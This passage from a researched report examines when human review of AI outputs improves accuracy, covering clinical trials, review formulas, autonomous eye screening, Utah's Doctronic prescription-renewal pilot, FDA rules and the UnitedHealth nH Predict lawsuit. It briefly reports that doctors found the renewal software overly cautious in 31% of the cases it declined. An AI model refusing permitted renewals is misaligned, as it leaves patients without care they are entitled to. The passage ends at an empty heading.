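The reader's expertise also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to assess skin conditions. Explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, the lead author, suggests that experts test an explanation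 against what they already know, while other people treat it as part of the evidence.

This is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Dratsch and Qazi, in which wrong advice clearly harmed qualified doctors' judgments. A skin photograph may be easier to judge than a long written case, but the radiologists also had the image in front of them and were still misled. Timing offers a partial explanation, since physicians in the skin study also deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first.

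Other studies are also mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that dermatologists were more accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone. In an experiment by Jabbour and others that AuntMinnieEurope summarises, clinicians given predictions from a systematically biased model were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased output sharply reduced the benefit to doctors and that showing further reasoning did not restore it. Explanations therefore seem to help people more in using good advice than in rejecting bad advice.

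### Would the model do better alone?

Review can also make results worse when the model is better than the reviewer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose up to six difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. Both groups could use ordinary reference tools. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points had a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

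In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 *JAMA* essay, Emanuel and others expect AI working alone to surpass doctors who use AI in some, perhaps many, medical workflows by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their evidence, which includes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but worsened them when the AI was better. Emanuel and others attribute this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate.

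The fifty-step example showed how a reviewer who spoils correct work can cancel the benefit of review. In general, if a model is right with probability m, and a reviewer has a catch rate c and a false overturn rate f, review improves accuracy only when

c(1 − m) > fm.

A reviewer who corrects half of a model's errors can still lower overall accuracy by changing too many correct answers to wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, the reviewer cancels out the benefit by spoiling about one correct answer in 18. If the model is right 98% of the time, the limit is about one in 98. Reviewers therefore need to be more careful as the model improves. This calculation counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who prevents the most harmful ones may be worthwhile even if overall accuracy falls.

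Goh and colleagues' trial is weaker evidence against review than it first appears. The doctors decided what to ask the chatbot, so they were not given the model's own answers, which scored 92%, to approve or reject. That score is also based on only 18 answers, three for each case, and the confidence interval for the model's lead over doctors without AI ran from 2 to 30 points.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) used the same cases and scoring rules to test a more structured arrangement, in which the doctor and a customised version of GPT-4 each assessed the case, and the system then compared their answers and criticised both. A trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gave 60 doctors AI training and then let only some of them use a model.

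| Arrangement | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional use of GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Structured comparison, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Structured comparison, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Optional use by trained doctors in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

*Diagnostic reasoning scores. The first row gives medians and the others give means.*

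The structured system closed most of the gap between doctors with AI and AI alone, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as it had in the earlier trial, so Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the system's design. The later group of doctors also had more experience with AI, which may have helped. Still, doctors with AI did not score higher than AI alone in any of these trials.

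Reviews of the research have found similar results. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI rarely make up fully for each other's weaknesses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that people working with a language model scored an average of 4.9 points higher than people working alone on combined scores for diagnosis and management. But that figure comes from two studies, and the predicted range for a new study is from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested AI alone, adding a person did not consistently improve the results.

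A person can improve even a strong model's diagnoses, but giving a doctor a chatbot doesn't guarantee it. According to UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx*, the combined diagnoses of one clinician and one model were more accurate than those of either alone, which can happen when the two make different mistakes. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports a 2025 study by Lam and others in which physicians' input improved models' diagnoses of complex cases.

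Defenders of review reply that a written case gives both the physician and the AI facts that have already been gathered. Goh and colleagues point out that clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in their trial's cases, so it did not test interviewing patients or collecting data. They warn against using the trial to justify diagnosis without a physician. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that nearly all the data behind the *JAMA* essay come from written cases and simulations.

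This reply supports keeping a doctor who examines the patient, because that doctor can find facts the model was never given. It offers much less support for a reviewer who reads the same file as the model and approves its conclusion. The objection has probably grown stronger for finished files since 2023, because current models are much better than GPT-4.

Some evidence from real patients also supports AI autonomy, but only in narrow tasks that don't resemble diagnosing an unknown illness in an emergency department. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, described by Sánchez, an autonomous system for detecting eye disease found 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Medical Economics reports a 2023 trial in which patients using a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days with standard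 care.

Commercial and professional interests affect both sides of this debate. One of the essay's four authors runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and another has invested in Curai and OpenAI. On the other side, John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He appealed to what patients would want when they have chest pain. That is a legitimate consideration, but it doesn't show that review makes care more accurate.

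### Loss of skill

Even a good reviewer may get worse with practice if the practice consists mainly of agreeing with a machine. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and others. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

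According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the researchers did not randomly assign the examinations, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether it lasts.

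Later work has added more argument than data. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other direct evidence of skill loss. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that automating easy cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones and weakens the expertise they need to handle them. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure any loss of expertise.

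Patients may still benefit while the AI is running. In a randomized trial of similar technology, also covered by Sánchez, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. Loss of skill becomes dangerous when the system is unavailable or misses something. Emanuel and others treat this loss as a reason to rely less on human supervision, but it also makes a hospital more dependent on a system that its staff can no longer check. A catch rate measured when a hospital first installs a tool may overstate how many errors staff catch two years later. Sánchez proposes testing clinicians' unassisted performance and tracking how often they override the AI, though nobody has shown that these measures improve safety.

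### Comparing the remedies

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. In the skin study, seeing the AI's answer first made people defer to it more. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between the two orders, though doctors who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Liu and colleagues found greater benefit when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together.

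An example with invented numbers shows how these findings can all be true. Suppose that doctors who see the AI's answer first accept 98% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, while doctors who commit to their own answer first accept 93% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that doctors who reject a correct answer always make a wrong diagnosis, and that doctors who reject a wrong answer always make the right one.

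| | AI first | Own opinion first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI errors caught | 20% | 50% |
| Correct diagnoses if the AI is right 90% of the time | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Correct diagnoses if the AI is right 70% of the time | 74.6% | 80.1% |

Reviewers who answer before seeing the AI's answer catch more errors in both situations, but this improves the overall result only when the AI is wrong often enough. Trials with a strong model and no planted errors will therefore tend to favour showing the AI's answer first. A hospital that wants an independent check has a reason to have its reviewers answer first.

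The model also has to produce its answer independently of the doctor's. In one arrangement in Everett and colleagues' trial, the model received the doctor's answer with instructions to disregard it. In a sample of those cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had answered first. A better design would keep both answers hidden until the doctor and the model had finished.

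Targeted warnings have the most direct experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of such warnings with 72 physicians who had AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, then an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The rating was the average from three models of different families.

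Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the reminder and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The signal may also have looked better than it would in practice, because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations and the other three models were not especially likely to make the same ones. If the models did make the same error, it could get a green light, and the doctor might then trust it more.

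A second reader might catch errors that the first one accepts, but direct evidence is scarce. The best related trial, MASAI, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard reading by two people in 105,934 Swedish women. Sánchez reports that readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, while the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI. This is strong evidence that a program can help people when it marks something easy to check, but it does not show what a second person would add to the review of a language model's answers. Because wrong human advice misled doctors about as much as wrong AI advice, a second reader should probably work without seeing the first reader's conclusion.

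Training helps doctors use AI, but nobody has shown that it makes them good at rejecting wrong answers. In the Pakistani trial of 60 trained doctors, those with access to a model scored 27.5 points higher, after adjustment, than those without. Both groups had received the training, so this difference measures the benefit of access to the model rather than the course. There is better evidence for practice in the specialty than for a course about AI, since the most experienced radiologists and physicians were best at resisting bad advice. Hospitals could test training by randomly assigning some staff to practise on cases with planted errors, then measuring how many new errors they catch and how many correct answers they wrongly change.

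## Which outputs a person should check

Even a well-trained reviewer misses some errors and has limited time, so a hospital or bank has to decide which outputs a person should check. The choice depends on how often the model is wrong, how well the reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### When review reduces the number of errors

Let e be the model's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the false overturn rate. After review, the share of outputs that are wrong is

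e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes. The table below applies the formula to 1,000 cases, with a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs.

| | Model wrong in 8% of cases | Model wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 80 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 48 | 12 |
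| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 18 | 20 |
| Errors after review | 50 | 28 |

*Illustrative numbers, rounded.*

The same reviewer removes 30 errors from the weaker model's work and adds eight to the stronger model's. From the earlier condition for useful review, the break-even error rate is f/(c + f), or about 3.2% here. A reviewer who spoiled only 0.2% of correct outputs would reduce errors as long as the model's error rate was above about 0.3%.

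### Weighing errors by their harm

A count treats a missed haemorrhage and an unnecessary scan as equal. Suppose instead that an average model error costs L, an average false overturn costs S, and each review costs k. Review is then worthwhile if

ecL > (1 − e)fS + k.

The stronger model makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. Suppose one of them is a missed brain bleed that is as bad as 200 unnecessary scans, and every other error and every false overturn is as bad as one. Suppose also that the time spent on each review counts as a twentieth of a scan. On average, the reviewer prevents harm equal to about 131 scans, while the false overturns and the reviewer's time together count as about 70. Review is therefore worthwhile, even though it raises the number of errors from 20 to 28.

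Almost all of this benefit comes from the chance of catching the bleed. If the reviewer catches it less than about 29% of the time, the drawbacks of review outweigh its benefits, however many trivial errors it corrects. The same would be true if one of the 20 false overturns cancelled a scan for a patient with a bleed.

False alarms also cause problems. Sivanathan and colleagues list crowded emergency departments, cascades of further tests and alarm fatigue, and argue that a system that refers everyone only replaces one indiscriminate rule with another. Sending every output to a person has a similar weakness if the reviewer has only seconds for each one.

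In finance, a thorough check can take as long as redoing the work. Professionals in the Kensho study took 18.3 hours to build a spreadsheet, and graders needed more than 2.5 hours to score one. But scoring a spreadsheet against a rubric might not reveal the overlooked one-off gain in the earlier buyout example. To find it, a reviewer has to read the same filings and work out normal earnings again. Checking every input this way more or less means rebuilding the model.

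Whether a full rebuild is worthwhile depends on the decision. At an assumed $200 an hour, 18 hours of work costs $3,600. The overlooked gain led the investor to pay $1 billion for a company worth $900 million at the same multiple of earnings, so a rebuild pays for itself if it has at least a one-in-28,000 chance of preventing that $100 million mistake. But a fund that rebuilt the models of 300 companies before choosing one would spend more than $1 million. It should check a few important inputs for each company first, then rebuild only the model of the company it wants to buy.

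### Five ways to organise review

The next table compares five designs for the weaker model, which makes 80 errors in 1,000 outputs. It assumes that 300 of the outputs have low confidence scores and contain 60 of the errors.

| Design | Outputs reviewed | Errors that remain | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 1,000 | 50 | Errors that look right to a busy reviewer |
| Check low-confidence outputs | 300 | 49 | Confident errors |
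| Check the 100 outputs with the highest stakes | 100 | 77 | Dangerous cases that look routine |
| Check a random 100 after release | 100 | 80 | Most individual errors |
| Two people check everything separately, and a third settles disagreements | 1,000 twice, plus about 75 | 29 | Errors that mislead all the readers |

*Illustrative numbers. Every reviewer has the same catch rate and false overturn rate as before, their mistakes are independent, and high-stakes outputs are wrong as often as others.*

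Checking only the low-confidence outputs works slightly better than checking everything and takes less than a third of the effort. The model is wrong in just 2.9% of its confident outputs, which is below the break-even rate, so reviewing them would add more errors than it removed. However, this approach misses all 20 confident errors, some of which may be the most harmful.

Checking only the high-stakes outputs prevents few errors, but they are the serious ones. A bank can rank loans by size, and a hospital can review every order for a dangerous drug. Stakes are harder to judge when the decisive fact is missing. The woman who reported only a headache would look like a routine case, so a rule based on the recorded symptoms might never send her to a doctor.

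Reviewers should check a random sample of outputs to measure how often the model is wrong in cases that nobody would otherwise examine, including those where it is confident. This prevents almost no harm directly, because the outputs have already taken effect. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that removing the clinician from eye screening increases throughput and access but ends continual feedback. Checking a random sample restores some of that feedback.

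Small samples can easily miss rare errors, though. Decision2Care, the hospital agent described earlier, kept 269 cases and misdiagnosed four of them. A random sample of a tenth of those cases would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the four.

Two readers help mainly because their disagreements show which outputs a third person should check. If either reader could overturn an output alone, they would catch more of the model's errors but also wrongly change more of its correct answers, and 49 errors would remain. The full design, including the third person, costs more than twice as much as a single review, and its advantage shrinks if the readers rely on the same misleading document or see each other's conclusions.

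These designs work better in combination. A hospital could review all low-confidence and high-stakes outputs and take a random sample of the rest.

### Eye screening without a doctor's approval

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. In 2018, US regulators authorised the first autonomous system to screen for it. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, "autonomous" means that no physician reviews the images at the point of care. The system decides which patients should see a specialist, who then makes the diagnosis. The specialist can therefore correct a false alarm, but doesn't see the patients whose disease the system missed.

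*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of a newer system, AEYE-DS. It found 92% to 93% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89% to 94% of the others. As safeguards, the software rejects poor images and gives no result after six failed attempts. The studies excluded people who had symptoms such as blurred vision or had already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

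In the largest study, 12.3% of patients had the disease. At the accuracy measured there, in a group of 1,000 people the system would refer about 114 of the 123 who had the disease and wrongly clear the other nine. It would also refer about 76 people who did not need a referral. These are the manufacturer's own trials, and the largest had so few affected patients that the true detection rate could be from 83% to 97%.

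An AI screening system that misses some cases may still be better than no examination. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports a randomized trial in young people with diabetes, in which 100% completed an AI examination on the spot and 22% completed an eye examination after a standard referral. If 100 people have the disease, a system that examines all of them and detects 87% of cases finds 87, while a specialist who makes no errors but sees only 22 of them finds 22. Requiring a specialist to approve every result could therefore cause more missed disease than it prevents if it reduces the number of people screened.

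Accuracy in one setting does not guarantee accuracy in another. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a system used in India that detected 78.9% of retinopathy needing referral but only about nine of 34 eyes (26.5%) with diabetic macular edema, a swelling in the central retina. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a study in which one system's detection rate was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another.

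Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested a more cautious arrangement on a much larger scale. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, they ran eight commercial systems on images from 202,886 screening visits in London.

| Measure | Range across the eight systems |
|---|---|
| Retinopathy needing referral: cases detected | 83.7–98.7% |
| Proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form: cases detected | 95.8–99.5% |
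| No visible retinopathy: false alarms | 4.3–61.4% |

The first human graders found 96.4% of active proliferative cases, so the systems were about as good at detecting the disease most likely to cause blindness. In the proposed arrangement, a system replaces the first grader and people examine every image it flags. Retinal Physician adds that people would also examine a sample of the images it clears, a random 10% in one evaluation. The London service already rechecks 10% of the images that its human graders judge free of disease.

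The choice of system greatly affects how much human work is saved. Retinal Physician estimates that the best system would remove 77% of England's 2.2 million yearly screenings from the human queue, and the worst only 26%. A safe system can still save little work if it raises many false alarms.

### Automated decisions on small loans

Lenders automated many decisions on credit cards and small loans long before language models existed, mostly with statistical scores. Suppose a lender earns $100 on a $1,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses $600 if the borrower defaults. The loan is profitable on average if the chance of default is below one in seven. A $50 review would take half the profit on a loan that is repaid, so the lender has reason to review only applicants near that threshold, where an extra fact could change the decision.

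The main weakness is that the lender finds out when an approved borrower defaults, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It can therefore have a low default rate and still wrongly refuse many applicants. To measure these wrongful refusals, the lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its system would reject and accept some losses. A lender that considers only its own profit may also review too few refusals, because the applicant bears most of the harm.

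### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah started a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic decides whether to renew prescriptions. The state temporarily waived some of its rules to allow this. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the software to renewing clinicians' existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. The software cannot start or change a treatment, or renew a controlled substance.

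Patients prove their identity and photograph their medicine's label or bottle, and the software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database. Patients then answer questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. The software must send complex or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Human review decreases in three phases.

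| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

This sequence is sensible, but the first two phases are too small to rule out rare errors. If the software made a dangerous mistake for one patient in 1,000, the first phase would have a 22% chance of including a case, and the first two phases together would have a 71% chance. The list of drugs includes apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, so a wrong renewal could be serious.

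Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the program's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Doctors considered the software overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

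The review process behind the 97% figure favored the software, because a second doctor reviewed a renewal only when the first had questioned it. The second review could clear a questioned renewal but could not catch a mistake that the first doctor had approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would reduce unnecessary referrals but could also let through more unsafe renewals, so doctors would need to measure both after any change.

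After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic itself analysed the cases in which doctors and its software disagreed, and rated none above minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctors were still approving every renewal in August, so these results cannot show how safe the software is without that review.

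Doctors' organisations object to the later phases. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every decision. The American College of Physicians argues that renewals are harder than they look, since a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication from the drug. Agreement rates would not capture this benefit if the reviewing doctor sees only what the software collected.

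The evidence for autonomous primary care has a similar gap. The best-known result, from Saenz and others, covers only encounters with a single, fairly clear problem.

### Will review always be necessary?

CFA Institute's *Keynesian Folly* (2026) argues that finance will always need human oversight because markets change in response to the models used in them. When an algorithm finds a profitable pattern, other traders exploit it too, and the profit disappears. Past data also cannot prepare a model for an unprecedented central bank intervention. The essay concludes that people will always have to judge whether a pattern has a plausible economic cause and whether conditions have changed.

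This is a good argument for watching trading models closely. It applies much less to bookkeeping, because the right account for a staff bonus doesn't change when other firms automate their books. People also misjudge unprecedented events. The essay compares markets to the formal systems in Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but those theorems concern mathematical proof and don't imply that a trading system needs a human supervisor.

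Changing conditions are also a better reason to monitor a model than to have a person approve each output. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 2% to 8% after a market shock. In the first example, full review added errors at 2% and removed them at 8%. A random sample of 100 outputs a month would contain two errors on average before the shock and eight after it, and the firm could use that increase as a signal to bring back full review.

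Accountability is a separate argument for permanent review, since a patient harmed by a rare mistake still needs someone to answer for it. The American College of Physicians opposes independent AI renewals partly for this reason. But someone can be answerable without having approved the case. The manufacturer of the first autonomous eye-screening system assumes liability by contract, though *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. Public trust may be another reason to keep people involved. In surveys cited by Retinal Physician, patients and practitioners supported AI in eye screening provided humans kept oversight.

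Emanuel and others, by contrast, expect some medical workflows to do better without case-by-case review as models improve. The review formula supports this view where errors are similarly serious, because any reviewer with a fixed false overturn rate eventually does more harm than good. Reviewers may also become less attentive as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would see 999 correct outputs for every wrong one.

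Some critics of current autonomous systems would accept them with better evidence. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Sivanathan and colleagues propose three requirements for autonomous triage: tests that withhold facts from the model, scores that penalise both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals, and evidence that results with simulated patients predict results with real ones.

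A system could meet all of these conditions, so they do not require permanent review. But it is hard to show that the most harmful errors are rare enough. To be reasonably sure that a dangerous error occurs less than once in 10,000 cases, researchers would need about 30,000 cases without one, checked by reviewers who could recognise it. By comparison, Utah's two phases of full review cover 1,250 patients.

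## What law and regulators require of human reviewers

Even a system that handled 30,000 cases without a dangerous error might eventually injure someone, and that person would want to know who was responsible. Unlike a model, a doctor can lose a licence, pay damages and answer questions under oath, and a patient or client can sue a hospital, bank or software company. The law therefore has a reason to involve people however accurate the model is.

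### Who answers for a mistake

A medical board can revoke a doctor's licence, and a patient can sue a doctor whose care fell below the standard of a competent colleague. Following an AI model's advice does not by itself excuse the doctor. In finance, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. They have this duty whether an AI agent or accountants prepared the figures.

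Firms can also be responsible. Employers are often liable for their staff's mistakes, and manufacturers for defective products. A new EU directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective program will be able to claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it could help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program but not an investor who lost money on a faulty forecast.

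None of these duties requires a person to approve every case, but some other rules do. Those rules differ on what counts as a real check.

### Software that a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, regulates medical devices, including some software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress exempted certain software for clinicians in 2016 and that the FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption in January 2026. The software has to meet four criteria:

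- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and laboratory results.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software therefore can't qualify for the exemption unless the clinician can check its advice, but that alone is not enough. The FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected values in the patient's record. That could alert a doctor to a missing blood test, but probably not to a symptom nobody asked about.

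When a decision is urgent, the FDA does not accept that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
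| Suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Suggests one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |

Software that advises patients also meets the definition of a device, so the exemption would not cover the consumer tool that missed the warning signs of a brain haemorrhage.

The FDA justifies its rule on urgent decisions by saying that automation bias increases under time pressure, citing a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision systems. The claim is plausible, but in the experiments with mammograms and written cases, doctors also followed wrong advice when there was no emergency.

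A more serious weakness is that the criterion concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do, not what they actually do. A report that explains its sources clearly could qualify even if a busy specialist spends 15 seconds on it. With language models, a developer can show which guideline a recommendation matches, but it is much harder to show that the model relied on that guideline. The FDA's recommendations are not binding, and developers may satisfy the criterion in other ways.

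Under the exemption, software can also face less scrutiny before sale because a clinician is expected to catch its mistakes. An autonomous eye-screening system must satisfy the FDA before it is sold, but a tool that comments on a doctor's notes might not have to. Yet the Kenyan officers often followed harmful advice from such a tool.

### Who may refuse treatment or renew a prescription

Insurance rules are stricter about denials. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare, require a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review a decision before the plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. California has gone further. Since January 2025, only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or change care there on grounds of medical necessity, and an insurer's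 AI tool must consider the patient's own circumstances, not only group data.

These rules let insurers automate approvals. That makes sense when the main concern is the patient, because a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrongful denial can leave someone without treatment. Medicare's WISeR pilot follows the same principle.

Prescribing normally requires a licensed professional too, but Utah has waived some of its rules for Doctronic's renewal software. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that patients who keep refilling a prescription without a fresh assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that the safeguards were "designed to replicate the standard of care". This assurance is less convincing for the pilot's last phase, when doctors will check only a sample of renewals.

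The Utah Department of Commerce's final agreement still requires Doctronic to give patients its name and contact details, and to disclose that they are dealing with generative AI, before discussing a renewal. State cybersecurity law also continues to apply in full. Each renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. This limits how long a single mistake can last, although a patient could renew the wrong drug again.

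Utah has since made a second agreement, for renewals of mental health prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce describes it as a 12-month test to gather evidence before the state makes any permanent change to the law. The department justifies the test by citing a shortage of providers that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate behavioural care. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives similar reasons for the Doctronic pilot. Improving access is a legitimate reason to relax a licensing rule, but it doesn't settle who should compensate a patient if the software renews a prescription for a dangerous drug.

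### A lawsuit over who made the decision

A rule that a clinician must make or review each denial is easy to satisfy without careful review. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said its review system was a simple tool to speed up payment and did not use AI.

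The best-documented court case concerns UnitedHealth and nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023. They allege that the company used the program to refuse payment for care in breach of their insurance agreements (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth says that it uses nH Predict only as a guide to the help a patient may need, not to decide coverage.

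The plaintiffs' complaint alleges that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, appeals are a poor safeguard because almost nobody uses them. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win about 180, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800. The figures do not show that 90% of all denials were wrong, because those 99,800 were never reviewed and patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal.

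The UnitedHealth case has survived because of a promise in the plan documents. *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, reports that the documents said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In 2025 the court dismissed other claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let the plaintiffs pursue breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Those claims depend on who made the decisions, so leaving them to a program could break the promise even if the program was right every time.

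The plaintiffs calculate damages by the same logic. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they argue that one measure of their loss is the "price premium", the extra amount they paid for insurance that did not work as promised. This measure could apply even to a member whose treatment the program had correctly judged unnecessary.

According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025), UnitedHealth asked to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" for the named plaintiffs. The court refused in September 2025, finding that splitting the process would cause delay and duplicate litigation. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the court later allowed further discovery because the claims concern whether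 the insurer kept its contractual promises.

None of these rulings establishes that UnitedHealth did what the plaintiffs allege. As of the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the two sides had not agreed on any facts. In May 2026 the court reset the deadlines for expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action, and in August the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

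If the case reaches trial, the record of what the physicians did will matter more than their signatures. The share of decisions they changed would be ambiguous evidence. If they overturned 1% of the program's proposed denials, the program might have been wrong 1% of the time, with the physicians catching every error, or wrong 10% of the time, with the physicians catching one error in ten. An independent review of a sample, like the one suggested for Medicare's pilot, could show which was true. Records of how long each physician spent and which documents they opened would also help.

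### Brokers, banks and refused loans

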